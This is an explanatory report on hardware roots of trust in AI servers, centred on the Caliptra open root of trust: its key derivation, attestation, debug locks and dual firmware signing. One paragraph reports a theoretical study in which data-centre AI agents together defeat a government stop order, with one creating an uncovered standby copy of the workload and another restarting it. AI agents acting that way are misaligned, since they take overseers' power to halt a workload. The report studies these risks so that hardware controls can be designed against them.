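# Security architectures of hyperscaler AI chips and the Caliptra open root of trust

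## What does a root of trust do in an AI server, and what would shared control mean?

A root of trust is the small piece of hardware and fixed code that every later security check on a computing device depends on. It starts before the rest of the device, checks or records the code that runs next, and holds the secret the device uses to prove its identity. Phones, laptops, and the servers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) contain roots of trust.

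Google, Amazon and Microsoft, three of the largest cloud companies, design their own AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation. Google's is the TPU, Amazon's is Trainium and Microsoft's is Maia. Each company also builds security hardware around its chips. Nvidia, the best-known seller of accelerators, designed its own root of trust. Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia also develop Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that any data-centre chipmaker can build into its products. Whoever controls a root of trust decides which code a chip will run, so the choice of design affects how many parties have some control over AI computing.

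### The devices inside an AI server

An AI server contains many small computers. A host processor runs the operating system and hands out work. Accelerators do the heavy arithmetic, and network cards link the server to other servers. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets staff switch the server on, read its sensors and update it remotely, even while the host processor is off.

Each of these devices runs firmware, the low-level code that starts a device and controls its hardware. Firmware stays in place when the power goes off. The US standards agency NIST says in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) that owners may rarely or never update firmware during a device's life.

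The DGX B200 is a server with eight accelerators. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists separate firmware versions for its BMC, the host's start-up code, the accelerators, the switches that connect them, the network adapters, the drives and the power supplies. Intel, Broadcom, Samsung, Micron and Delta are among the companies that make these parts. Updating the half of the server that holds the host processor takes about 85 minutes if staff update the parts one after another.

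Other servers are no simpler, and some systems contain "tens or hundreds of microcontrollers", according to *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft that NIST finalised the following year. Regenscheid warned that an attacker who reached this firmware could permanently disable a machine or plant persistent malware there. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove such malware, because the firmware sits underneath it.

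### Hashes, signatures, fuses and boot ROM

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated hash. For example, "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit, but their hashes under SHA-256, a widely used function, begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

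A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a private key. The signer keeps this key secret and can give the matching public key to anyone. To sign firmware, a company hashes the file and uses its private key to compute a signature from the hash. Any device with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but it cannot produce a new signature.

The device needs a public key that an attacker cannot replace. Chip designers use one-time-programmable fuses, tiny memory cells that the factory can change from 0 to 1 and nobody can change back. Fuses take up room on the chip, so the factory often burns in only a hash of the public key. The full key comes with the firmware, and the chip hashes it and compares the result with the hash stored in the fuses. Fuses can also record the oldest firmware version that the chip will accept, which prevents an attacker from reinstalling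 an older, genuine release with a known flaw.

No earlier code can verify the code that makes the first check, so designers put that code in boot ROM, read-only memory whose contents are fixed in the silicon at the factory. Neither an attacker nor the vendor can rewrite it. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding bugs in roots of trust with AI agents, points out that a flaw in boot ROM persists in every device that ships with it.

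### A start-up with one altered byte

An accelerator might start in three stages: boot ROM, a short loader, and the main firmware. The loader and main firmware are stored in a flash memory chip. Someone with access to that chip could open a debugging port by changing one byte of the main firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification notes that debugging features can give an operator access to unencrypted data from any customer's work.

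1. Power reaches the accelerator and the boot ROM runs.
2. The boot ROM reads the loader and the vendor's public key from flash. It compares the hash of the key with the fuses, then checks the signature on the loader. Both checks succeed, and the loader runs.
3. The loader hashes the main firmware. Because of the altered byte, the hash no longer fits the vendor's signature. The check fails, and the accelerator either stops or loads a clean copy.

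In secure boot, each stage runs the next only if the next stage has a valid signature. An attacker who changes the firmware cannot produce a valid signature for it without the vendor's private key. Signing it with a different key would also fail, because that key's hash would not match the one stored in the fuses.

However, secure boot accepts anything the key holder signs. If an engineer at the vendor or a thief with a copy of the private key changed the byte, the altered firmware would carry a valid signature and run normally.

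Measured boot leaves a trace in this case. Each stage records a hash of the next one, called a measurement, before handing over. A common method keeps the record in a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The boot ROM adds the loader's hash to the register, and the loader adds the main firmware's hash. If one byte of either is altered, the register's final value differs from the expected one. Code that runs later can add more values to the register, but it has no practical way to restore the expected value before the next restart.

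Measured boot on its own stops nothing, so someone has to look at the record. Attestation makes that possible from a distance. The party doing the checking, the verifier, sends the device a fresh random number. The root of trust replies with a report that contains this number, the measurements and security settings such as the state of the debugging port, and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip. A certificate from the vendor shows that the key belongs to a genuine device. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of acceptable values. The random number prevents an attacker from sending in an old report from a time when the device was clean. (Caliptra also derives some of a device's keys from the measurements, so that altered firmware ends up with different keys.)

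According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on the identity of AI systems, the benefit is that an outside party can check what is running, and on which hardware, without trusting the software running on it. The paper uses the vocabulary of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, which distinguishes the "verifier", who assesses a report, from the "relying party", who acts on the result. Often one organisation does both jobs, and "verifier" then covers both.

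An operator's systems can act on the result automatically. Each machine in Google's data centres needs a cryptographic credential to communicate with the others, according to a Google description last updated in May 2024. The machine's root of trust unlocks the credential only if the measured software matches Google's policy. A server with an altered byte in its start-up firmware might switch on, but it could not join its cluster or receive work until Google's systems had repaired it.

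None of this removes the need to trust someone. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that attestation shifts trust to the vendor's certificates and the verifier's independence. If a vendor certified a fake device, or a verifier approved whatever the operator ran, every signature could be valid and the attestation would still be worthless.

### Separate chips and built-in roots of trust

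A root of trust can be a separate security chip on the circuit board (discrete) or a block inside the processor or accelerator (integrated). The most familiar discrete design is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standardised chip that stores measurements and signs reports about them. The DGX B200 contains a TPM and other root-of-trust chips, each with its own firmware.

A server builder can choose a discrete chip independently of the processor and use the same model in very different machines, but the wiring between the chip and the processor is a weak point. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft from the industry body behind the TPM standard, explains that a processor typically sends its measurements to the TPM as commands over a simple connection called an SPI bus. An attacker can insert a small device, called an interposer,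 into that connection.

In the example of the altered byte, the interposer would discard the true measurement of the main firmware and send the TPM the measurement of the clean version. The TPM would then sign a valid report about firmware that never ran. The attacker could also divert the true measurements to a second TPM, possibly a software one, while sending the expected values to the real TPM.

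At the 2022 Open Source Firmware Conference, a Google engineer said that the equipment needed to compromise the TPM on a modern server costs less than $30, and that the increasingly modular design of data-centre servers makes the attack simpler. The attack may not always require physical access. On some systems a programmable chip already sits between the processor and the TPM, and the Trusted Computing Group warns that an attacker who gained remote control of that chip might use it as an interposer.

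An integrated root of trust has no exposed wires of this kind between itself and the processor. CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that hosts Caliptra's code, considers it much harder for a physical attacker to defeat. But Caliptra's threat model leaves out attacks that open the chip's package, and the root of trust still depends on other parts of the chip to deliver true measurements. A server can also use both designs. In the Trusted Computing Group's proposal, the processor uses an identity from its integrated root of trust to open a protected channel to the TPM, and records which TPM is at the other end so that a verifier can detect a substitute.

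Moving the root of trust from a separate chip into the processor affects control as well as security. A cloud company can specify a different security chip for its next circuit board, but it cannot remove a block from another company's processor, so it depends on the processor's designer for both the root of trust and the terms on which it works.

### Who does what

Every arrangement of this kind involves the same five roles. The table lists them for Google training its own model on TPUs and for a start-up renting Nvidia accelerators from a cloud company.

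| Role | What it does | Google trains its own model | A start-up rents accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Designs the chip, certifies its identity and signs its firmware | Google | Nvidia |
| Owner | Owns the deployed device and may hold a firmware signing key of its own | Google | The cloud company |
| Operator | Runs the data centre day to day | Google | The cloud company |
| Tenant | Runs a workload on the operator's machines | Google's AI teams | The start-up |
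| Verifier | Checks attestations and decides whether to trust the device | Google | The start-up, the cloud company or an outside auditor |

The table is a simplification, because a server contains parts from many vendors and each part may have its own signing key. Even so, the rental case involves three companies with separate interests, any of which might object to what another does. Where Google fills every role, one company controls the checks even when they work as designed.

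### Why one company's control worries people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how a small group could use AI to seize power illegitimately. Even a dictator today relies on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do those jobs, a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company might no longer need their consent. A person with exclusive access to systems that surpassed the best human experts could also set millions of copies to work on weapons, hacking and political strategy. The argument concerns AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, when the report came out.

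Forethought's recommendations include security that holds against a company's most senior executives, permissions that require several people, and decision-making spread across companies, governments and countries. Most of these concern access to AI models, but hardware also matters because running millions of copies of a model takes many chips. A rule built into the chips would be harder for an executive to overrule than a written policy, unless that executive could order new firmware that removes it.

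### Three powers that parties might share

Shared control means that no single party can change or use the hardware in a specified way without the consent of others. The parties have to be independent for this to offer much protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, calls for two people to authorise critical operations on protected models. That guards against a rogue employee or a stolen password, but offers much less protection against a chief executive who gives orders to both people.

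Cryptography can enforce consent across organisations too. A chip can require signatures from several parties, or *n* parties can hold shares of a key such that any *k* of them can sign. If at least *k* of *n* parties must approve an action, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block it. A two-of-three rule therefore takes two refusals to block an action, while under a three-of-three rule one refusal or one lost key blocks it. Requiring several approvals also slows decisions, most obviously when a security flaw needs an urgent repair.

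What the parties share could be any of three powers, and an arrangement that covers one need not cover the others.

The power to **approve firmware** belongs to whoever holds the signing keys that the chip accepts. If the chip requires signatures from both vendor and owner, as Caliptra does for its own firmware, each can block a change that the other wants. Signing doesn't tell either of them what the chip will later compute, because the same approved firmware can run a medical model or a cyberweapon.

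**Verifying what runs.** Verification is probably the easiest of the three to share, since a regulator, a tenant and an owner can all check the same device without interfering with one another. They need a way to reach the device, the vendor's certificates and a list of acceptable measurements, and the operator or vendor may control all of these. A verifier can only report problems, and has no control over the machine, unless something depends on its result, such as the release of a decryption key.

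The power to **permit or stop a workload** now lies mainly with the operator, whose software assigns jobs to machines. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a scheme in which an accelerator works only under a signed licence that names a model, an amount of computing and a period of time. The paper treats the holder of the licence-signing key as the real governing authority, and suggests dividing the key among stakeholders or placing it with a regulator or escrow agent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that would require several states to approve a large training run. Existing engineering falls well short of these proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates on-chip metering of computation as still needing research and development.

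A party with the power to stop a workload also needs some power over restarts. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) models a data centre in which five AI agents have separate duties and the government has ordered a workload to stop. No agent could defeat the order alone from the model's starting state, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents could. In one case, the scheduler classed the workload as critical and created a standby copy that the order did not cover, and another agent, responsible for keeping services running, restarted it. Both agents had permission for what they did. The analysis is theoretical and involved no running system, but any real arrangement would have to prevent such restarts.

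The three powers are not equal. A licence check or a meter on the chip would depend on firmware or fixed hardware. If several governments shared the licence key but one company could still sign new firmware alone, that company could remove any check the firmware carried out. Attestation might reveal the change, but only to a verifier with access to the machine, and only after the new code had started to run.

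## How does Caliptra give a chip an identity and record what it booted?

Caliptra began because cloud servers contain chips from many suppliers, and each supplier might build its own root of trust or leave one out. At the Hot Chips (2023) conference, the project's founders showed a system with two different roots of trust and a device with none. They called this variety a "massive drain" on their operations and their customers' experience. Some customers check the measurements of the machines they rent, so they see the inconsistencies too.

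SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, reported around the time of the launch that Microsoft and Google had wanted different roots of trust in their own and their partners' chips. AMD received both requests and tried to reconcile them. In the Open Compute Project's *Cloud Security Integrating Trust into Every Chip*, Google's Partha Ranganathan said the industry could jointly harden one block and trust it across very different chips.

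The founders also wanted transparency. They compared Caliptra to a door that records who enters a room, regardless of the room's décor. A chipmaker could keep the rest of its design secret, and outsiders would need to examine only Caliptra.

### From announcement to version 2.1

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in October 2022 at a summit of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs. Their first contribution was version 0.5 of the specifications. Mark Russinovich and Bryan Kelly of Microsoft promised that the hardware design would follow, along with firmware written in the Rust programming language. The project joined CHIPS Alliance on 13 December 2022 (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). The founders scheduled the hardware design and boot ROM for release in August 2023.

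Version 1.0 of the specification came out in March 2024 and version 2.0 in July 2025, according to CHIPS Alliance's revision history. Version 1 was a small block that identified a chip and stored measurements. Version 2.0 added an optional set of surrounding parts, the Caliptra subsystem, which can also control the chip's start-up. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the version 2.1 hardware design on 15 October 2025. This design added more post-quantum cryptography and L.O.C.K., a system that manages the encryption keys of storage drives.

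CHIPS Alliance (2026) published a programme for OCP's October 2026 summit that included talks on Caliptra 2.2, which can receive firmware over USB and comes with wider testing of individual hardware blocks.

### Four identities from one secret

Caliptra has its own small processor, memory and cryptographic circuits. It keeps keys in a hardware vault. Firmware can use a circuit to sign something with a key, but cannot read the key.

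The identities follow a standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) from the Trusted Computing Group. DICE relies on a keyed hash, HMAC, which takes a secret key and some data. The same key and data always give the same result, but nobody knows a practical way to compute the result without the key or to work back from the result to the key. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* describes the basic method, which uses the device's secret as the key and a description of the code as the data. The result is called a compound device identifier (CDI) and, despite its name, is itself a secret.

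Caliptra repeats this step, using each CDI as the key for the next. Leaving out some labels and settings, the specifications from CHIPS Alliance give this chain:

CDI₁ = HMAC(UDS, "idevid_cdi")

CDI₂ = HMAC(HMAC(CDI₁, "ldevid_cdi"), field entropy)

CDI₃ = HMAC(CDI₂, H(first firmware) ‖ security state ‖ H(owner's public key))

CDI₄ = HMAC(CDI₃, H(runtime firmware))

The unique device secret (UDS) is a random value that differs from chip to chip. Field entropy is random data that the owner can add later. The first firmware, called "first mutable code" (FMC), is the earliest code that can be updated. The runtime firmware then keeps running and answers requests. The security state includes the debug port setting.

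Each CDI also seeds a pair of signing keys, so the chip has four identities. Every private key except the last signs a certificate for the identity below it.

| Identity | Derived from | What it identifies | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID | CDI₁ | The device as it left the factory | The vendor |
| LDevID | CDI₂ | The device in its owner's hands | IDevID key |
| AliasFMC | CDI₃ | The device with a particular first firmware, security state and owner | LDevID key |
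| AliasRT | CDI₄ | The same device with a particular runtime firmware | AliasFMC key |

A verifier starts with the vendor's certificate and works down the table. The AliasFMC and AliasRT certificates contain the firmware hashes that the verifier checks.

Caliptra erases or withholds secrets as it boots. After a full power-on, its hardware decrypts the UDS, derives the first key from it and then clears the UDS. The boot ROM erases the IDevID private key once that key has signed the LDevID certificate. The first firmware withholds its own secret from the runtime firmware. An attacker who later takes over the runtime firmware can misuse that firmware's key, but cannot recover the earlier secrets needed to sign a certificate for other firmware.

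All of this depends on how the chip gets its UDS in the factory. Equipment outside the chip can generate the UDS and write it into the fuses, but the vendor must then ensure that nobody keeps a copy and that no two chips get the same secret. Version 2 can instead generate the UDS from a random number source inside Caliptra. The fuses hold the UDS in scrambled form, and the key that unscrambles it may be shared by a class of chips or unique to each. CHIPS Alliance prefers a unique key.

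The factory also has to certify the right key. The chip sends the vendor a request containing its IDevID public key, and the vendor signs a certificate for that key. In version 1.0, someone between the chip and the vendor could have replaced the request with one containing their own key and obtained a genuine certificate for a fake device. Version 2.0 added an integrity check for these requests. A mistake is hard to undo because the certificate is not renewable and has a specified expiry date of 31 December 9999.

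### A worked example

Real CDIs are 512 bits long, but three-digit numbers are enough to show the pattern. The rule here is to multiply the previous secret by 7, add the new input and keep the last three digits. (This rule is easy to reverse, so it would be useless for security.)

In this example, the device secret is 412, the fixed label is 100 and the field entropy is 250. The first firmware has the hash 318, and the runtime firmware has the hash 527. The debug port adds 0 if it is locked and 1 if it is open.

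- IDevID: 7 × 412 + 100 = 2984, which leaves 984.
- LDevID: 7 × 984 + 250 = 7138, which leaves 138.
- AliasFMC: 7 × 138 + 318 + 0 = 1284, which leaves 284.
- AliasRT: 7 × 284 + 527 = 2515, which leaves 515.

The next table changes one thing at a time.

| What changed | IDevID | LDevID | AliasFMC | AliasRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 984 | 138 | 284 | 515 |
| Runtime firmware (new hash 063) | 984 | 138 | 284 | **051** |
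| First firmware (new hash 871) | 984 | 138 | **837** | **386** |
| Field entropy (new value 609) | 984 | **497** | **797** | **106** |
| Debug port open | **100** | **950** | **969** | **310** |

A change affects its own row of the chain and every row below it. If the vendor signs a runtime update that contains a back door, the boot ROM accepts the signature, and the device still proves that it is the same physical chip with the same owner. But it now has a different AliasRT key, and the certificate for that key contains the new firmware's hash. The malicious firmware cannot use the old key, because computing it requires secret 284, which the first firmware did not pass on. A verifier that has not approved the new hash will reject the device.

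Opening the debug port changes every key, including the first, because Caliptra then replaces the UDS with a well-known debug value (000 in the example). The vendor never certified the resulting IDevID, so the device can no longer show that it is genuine.

If firmware encrypts data with a key that changes with every update, the next version cannot decrypt it. Caliptra's boot ROM therefore derives a second series of keys from the LDevID secret, one for each security version number. The vendor raises this number when it fixes a serious flaw. Firmware with security version number 5 can compute the keys for 5 and below, but not for 6. This lets updated firmware read old data, but prevents older, flawed firmware from reading data encrypted with the key for a higher number.

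### Field entropy and stolen secrets

Suppose a thief in the supply chain copies an accelerator's UDS before the buyer receives the chip. The thief can compute the IDevID private key, and every key that follows from it, on an ordinary computer. That computer could then answer attestation requests as if it were the accelerator. A tenant who trusted the answers might send it the decryption key for a confidential model.

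Field entropy protects against this theft. Caliptra has two slots for it, each with 16 bytes of fuses. When a new chip arrives, the owner tells it to fill a slot, and the chip should mix a value from the owner with its own random numbers. After the next restart, the chip has a new LDevID. The owner records this identity and from then on accepts only that identity from the chip. The thief has the UDS but not the field entropy, so they cannot compute the new key.

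The scheme is vulnerable when the owner first registers the new LDevID. The owner would normally check that the IDevID key signed it, but the thief also has that key and could sign a false LDevID. CHIPS Alliance therefore advises owners to program the fuses in a "clean room environment" and not to rely on the IDevID signature alone. An owner might connect to the chip directly, so that no remote attacker can answer in its place.

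Field entropy does not help if a thief reads the fuses after the owner has filled them, for example while the chip is away for repair. The specification provides no general service for revoking an LDevID, so an owner has to keep a list of the ones it accepts or revoke a certificate higher in the chain. A second-hand buyer may find both slots full, in which case the device would still work, but with entropy that a previous owner chose. Owners can also leave the slots empty, but then the LDevID protects them no better than the IDevID does.

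Engineers were working on these limits in 2026. At the October summit, two Microsoft engineers were due to present a way to refresh a chip's certificates without large amounts of fuse storage. Another talk, from Google and AMD, was about a standard way for data-centre operators and tenants to install their own identity certificates. Without a standard, each vendor has required separate, proprietary work. The speakers expected Caliptra to adopt the new method, which would let owners and tenants rely less on the vendor's certificates.

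### Opening the debug port

Engineers use a debug port to pause a processor and read its memory when looking for a fault. How Caliptra protects its secrets from this port depends on its security state, which combines whether the port is locked with whether the chip is in the unprovisioned, manufacturing or production stage. The specification defines a chip as secure only if the port is locked and the chip has reached manufacturing or production.

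The hardware erases Caliptra's secrets before it opens the port on a production chip. The specification also requires the surrounding chip to put Caliptra into an insecure state whenever the chip enters a debug mode. Locking the port again requires a full restart, so nobody can open it, tamper with a running device and restore the old keys without being noticed.

In the version 2 subsystem, opening the port on a production chip takes permission from a key holder:

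1. The requester asks for one of up to eight levels of access.
2. Caliptra replies with the device's identifier and a fresh random number.
3. The requester returns both, signed with two algorithms.
4. Caliptra compares the hash of the requester's public keys with a hash stored for that level, and then checks the signatures.

The identifier limits the permission to one device, and the random number limits it to one use. Even so, the debug keys give their holder a form of control separate from the firmware keys. The chipmaker decides what each level opens in the rest of the chip. If several parties shared the power to approve firmware but one company kept the debug keys, that company might have another way to access the chip.

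### Passive mode: measuring the rest of the chip

So far the chain covers only Caliptra's own firmware. An accelerator also runs a lot of other firmware, which Caliptra can handle in two ways. Passive mode is the older and simpler one.

1. Power reaches the chip, and Caliptra's boot ROM and the chip's own boot ROM both start.
2. The chip's boot ROM hashes the chip's first firmware and sends the hash to Caliptra before running the firmware.
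3. The chip passes Caliptra its firmware. Caliptra checks the signatures, derives the AliasFMC and AliasRT keys, and starts it.
4. Each later stage of the chip's firmware hashes the next one and sends the hash to Caliptra before handing over.
5. When a verifier asks, Caliptra signs a report containing all these measurements.

Step 3 can come earlier or later, but Caliptra's boot ROM can hold only eight measurements before its firmware is running. If the chip sends more, attestation has to stay off until the next full restart.

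In the earlier example of an accelerator with one altered byte in its main firmware, the loader hashes that firmware and sends Caliptra the unexpected hash. Caliptra records the hash, but the accelerator's own secure boot determines whether the firmware runs.

An attacker who replaces the loader with one that sends a false hash will fail if the chip's boot ROM is sound, because the ROM measures the false loader before running it. An attacker who exploits a bug in the genuine loader could send a false hash undetected, because that loader's own measurement would look normal. The CHIPS Alliance threat model lists the possibility that a chip sends Caliptra manipulated measurements, but the countermeasures column is blank. A verifier relying on passive mode therefore has to trust the vendor's start-up code as well as Caliptra's.

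According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*, version 1.2 added a way for a chip to check whether firmware is on an approved list. In passive mode, the chip's own firmware still has to act on the result.

### Subsystem mode: deciding what may run

In subsystem mode, Caliptra also authorises the chip's other firmware. The subsystem adds a second small processor, the manufacturer control unit (MCU), which runs the chipmaker's start-up code. It also adds controllers for the fuses and the chip's lifecycle state, and a connection that lets the server's BMC send firmware.

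1. The BMC sends Caliptra its firmware. The boot ROM checks the signatures, measures the firmware and starts it.
2. The BMC sends a signed manifest, which lists the approved hash of each remaining piece of firmware. Caliptra checks the signatures on the manifest.
3. The BMC sends the MCU's firmware, and Caliptra writes it into memory that the MCU cannot yet reach.
4. Caliptra hashes this firmware and compares the result with the manifest. If they match, Caliptra sets a hardware signal that lets the MCU run it.
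5. The MCU fetches the rest of the chip's firmware and asks Caliptra to authorise each piece in the same way.

With the altered byte, the comparison in step 5 would fail and Caliptra would withhold its signal. How much protection this gives depends on how the chipmaker uses the signal. It can drive a wire that physically holds back another processor on the chip until Caliptra approves that processor's firmware. But each chipmaker designs the wiring outside the subsystem, and the specification only makes recommendations for it, so two chips that both use subsystem mode could differ in this respect. Protection would be weaker if the MCU read Caliptra's result and then determined what to do, because a flaw in the MCU's firmware could bypass the check.

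### Updates without a restart

Cloud companies prefer to update firmware while a machine keeps running. This complicates measurement, because a record of only the current version would not show what ran before it.

Suppose runtime version B has a serious flaw, while A and C are sound. One device moves from A to C. Another moves from A to B and then to C, and an attacker uses the flaw while B is running. Both devices now run C. Caliptra distinguishes them with two registers: one holds the measurement of the current firmware, and the other accumulates every version since the last full restart. With the hashing rule used for measured boot, and starting from an initial value of zero, the second register would contain:

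first device: H(H(0 ‖ A) ‖ C)

second device: H(H(H(0 ‖ A) ‖ B) ‖ C)

The verifier also receives a log of the updates, repeats the hashing, and checks that the result matches the register's value. The log needs no protection, because removing B from it would give the wrong result. Malicious code in version B could have altered other measurements kept in ordinary memory, but it could not have rewritten this register.

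Caliptra keeps a similar history for the chip's other components and counts their restarts. Its own first firmware cannot be updated live, because a new version would need a new AliasFMC certificate, and by then the boot ROM has erased the keys needed to make one. Keeping those keys available would have made them easier to steal.

### Post-quantum signatures

Caliptra's ordinary signatures use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. An attacker with such a computer could work out the vendor's private key from the public key and sign any firmware. Data-centre chips stay in use for years and their boot ROM never changes, so the designers had to include an alternative in the hardware from the start.

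Caliptra can check firmware signatures with LMS or ML-DSA. It uses either method alongside ECDSA, so an attacker would have to break both ECDSA and the method paired with it to forge firmware. LMS builds signatures out of hash functions, and each part of an LMS key can safely sign only once. Caliptra's settings allow 32,768 (2¹⁵) signatures per LMS key, and the vendor can have 32 keys, for a total of about a million signatures over the life of a chip design. Version 2.0 added ML-DSA, a newer US standard without this limit. Version 2 also signs its identity certificates with both ECDSA and ML-DSA.

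The new ML-DSA signatures take up 4,627 bytes each in Caliptra, compared with 96 for an ECDSA signature. Version 2.1 added ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on encryption keys. It protects against someone who records encrypted traffic today, hoping to decrypt it later.

### How large Caliptra is

The Caliptra subsystem contains 1,640,145 logic gates, the basic elements of a digital circuit. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, published a breakdown.

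| Block | Gates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum cryptography (Adams Bridge) | 521,368 | 32% |
| Elliptic-curve cryptography | 270,156 | 16% |
| MCU processor | 131,826 | 8% |
| Caliptra's own processor | 117,796 | 7% |
| Interfaces to the rest of the chip | 116,899 | 7% |
| Key vault | 84,576 | 5% |
| HMAC | 73,264 | 4% |
| AES encryption | 61,019 | 4% |
| Fuse controller | 58,157 | 4% |
| Everything else | 205,084 | 13% |

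Kelly puts cryptographic hardware at about 62% of Caliptra, excluding its 585 kilobytes of memory. The post-quantum block alone is more than four times the size of the main processor.

The version 2.0 document gives Caliptra's area as about a quarter of a square millimetre in modern manufacturing processes, while a large AI accelerator covers several hundred. Silicon area is therefore unlikely to stop a chipmaker from including it. Caliptra starts up and derives its chain of identities in under 200 milliseconds.

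Caliptra's growth may matter more for security than for cost. At the launch, Kelly told SemiAnalysis that good security technologies often weaken as managers add features to them, and said "We want to keep Caliptra very clean and lean." Since then the project has added the subsystem and drive encryption. In 2026 engineers from Marvell and Altera proposed that Caliptra also distribute encryption keys to other blocks across a chip. Each addition has a use, and the drive-encryption design includes barriers to separate it from Caliptra's other keys. But outsiders now have much more to examine than if Caliptra only recorded what a chip booted.

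### What the specification leaves to chipmakers

Caliptra's threat model covers attackers who can touch the chip's pins, heat or cool it, measure its electromagnetic emissions, or disturb its power supply. A well-timed dip in voltage can make a processor skip an instruction, possibly the one that rejects a bad signature. The model excludes attacks inside the chip's package, such as probing the circuits under a microscope.

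The project also leaves several jobs to each chipmaker:

- fitting the design to a particular factory's process, including its memory and analogue parts
- physical defences in the layout of the circuits
- testing and initialising the finished chips
- obtaining security certification.

The open code contains some defences of its own, and the specification calls for chipmakers to shield the fuses well enough that reading them would destroy the chip. However, two companies could build chips from identical Caliptra code that differ greatly in their resistance to physical attack, and a reader of the public code could not tell which chip was more resistant.

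This matters more for shared control than for ordinary cloud security. A cloud company usually worries about a thief or dishonest employee with limited time. If several governments or companies relied on Caliptra to hold one another to an agreement, the likely attacker would be the party that owned the building, and it would have thousands of chips to practise on.

Certification applies to a finished product, so certifying one chip would provide little information about another. The work was still under way in 2026, when Samsung engineers were due to discuss how the drive-encryption system could meet FIPS, the US government's requirements for cryptographic hardware.

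### Which chips contain Caliptra?

Axiado, a small company, makes the clearest claim about Caliptra in a product. It says that Caliptra 1.0 is an option in its Trusted Control/Compute Unit family of chips, which manage and secure servers. Axiado says separately that Caliptra measures the firmware of the chip's own security block before that firmware runs. These are the vendor's own statements, and not every unit necessarily uses the option. The chip is a management controller, so these statements don't show whether any accelerator contains Caliptra.

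SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft were aiming to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD following soon after. The July 2025 specification calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, a chip-industry term for a technology that a company has committed to include in a future product. The specification doesn't give models or dates.

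Microsoft's October 2025 announcement of the new version, *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), described "broad adoption" since version 1.0, again without naming a chip. The storage-drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm helped develop the drive-encryption system, which suggests an interest in using it but does not establish that any of their drives contain it.

After speaking to engineers at the 2022 summit, SemiAnalysis predicted that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in all the computing, networking and storage-controller chips they buy. If they do, their purchasing power could spread Caliptra faster than any voluntary standard would.

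A customer with access to a device's attestation could check whether it uses Caliptra. The specification fixes the names in the certificates, such as "Caliptra 1.0 LDevID", and the vendor's signature ties those names to a particular device. A published certificate chain from a named AMD, Google or Microsoft chip would be much better evidence of this than another announcement.

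## Whose signatures does a Caliptra chip need before it runs new firmware?

Caliptra's own firmware needs two signatures, one from the vendor and one from the owner. The boot ROM rejects the firmware if either is missing or invalid. Under the CHIPS Alliance specification, the vendor signs to vouch that the firmware is genuine, and the owner signs to confirm that it wants the firmware on its devices. The rest of the chip's firmware can follow a different rule that lets the vendor, but not the owner, forgo its signature.

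### How the boot ROM checks both parties

Caliptra's firmware arrives as a single package. It contains public keys, signatures, a short header, a table of contents, the first firmware and the runtime firmware. The boot ROM then does the following:

1. It hashes the vendor's list of keys and compares the result with a hash that the factory burned into the fuses.
2. It finds the vendor's current key on that list and checks a second set of fuses to see whether the key has been revoked.
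3. It hashes the owner's public keys, which also come in the package. If the chip has a stored owner hash, the two must match.
4. It checks the vendor's signatures on the header, and then the owner's.
5. It compares the hash of the table of contents with the header, and the hashes of both pieces of firmware with the table.
6. It compares the firmware's security version number with the minimum in the fuses.

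Only the header is signed, but hashes tie the rest of the package to it. In version 2.1, each party signs once with ECDSA and once with a post-quantum method, so a package has four signatures, all of which must be valid.

The table of contents also records the exact version of the source code behind each piece of firmware. Caliptra's code is public, so an owner could compile that version and compare the hashes before signing. The comparison works only if the same source compiles to identical firmware each time.

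Step 3 has a gap because the owner hash is optional. If the hash is blank, Caliptra uses whichever owner key the package contains. An attacker with access to the flash memory could take a genuine vendor release, add their own owner key, and sign it. The attacker could not alter the vendor's code, but the chip would start with a release that the owner had never approved.

Attestation can reveal a substituted owner key. The AliasFMC certificate, which identifies the chip's first firmware and settings, contains a hash that covers the owner's keys and whether the fuses fix them. A verifier that knows the right values can recompute this hash, and it won't match if the owner key was substituted. The owner has to rely on this check when the fuses hold no owner hash, since a stored hash would prevent the substitution.

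### Who approves the rest of the chip's firmware?

In subsystem mode, Caliptra uses a signed manifest that can hold the approved hashes of up to 127 pieces of firmware, according to CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest*. The vendor and the owner sign it with separate manifest keys, which they endorse with their main firmware keys. A company could keep its main keys locked away and let the team that writes the accelerator's firmware use the manifest keys.

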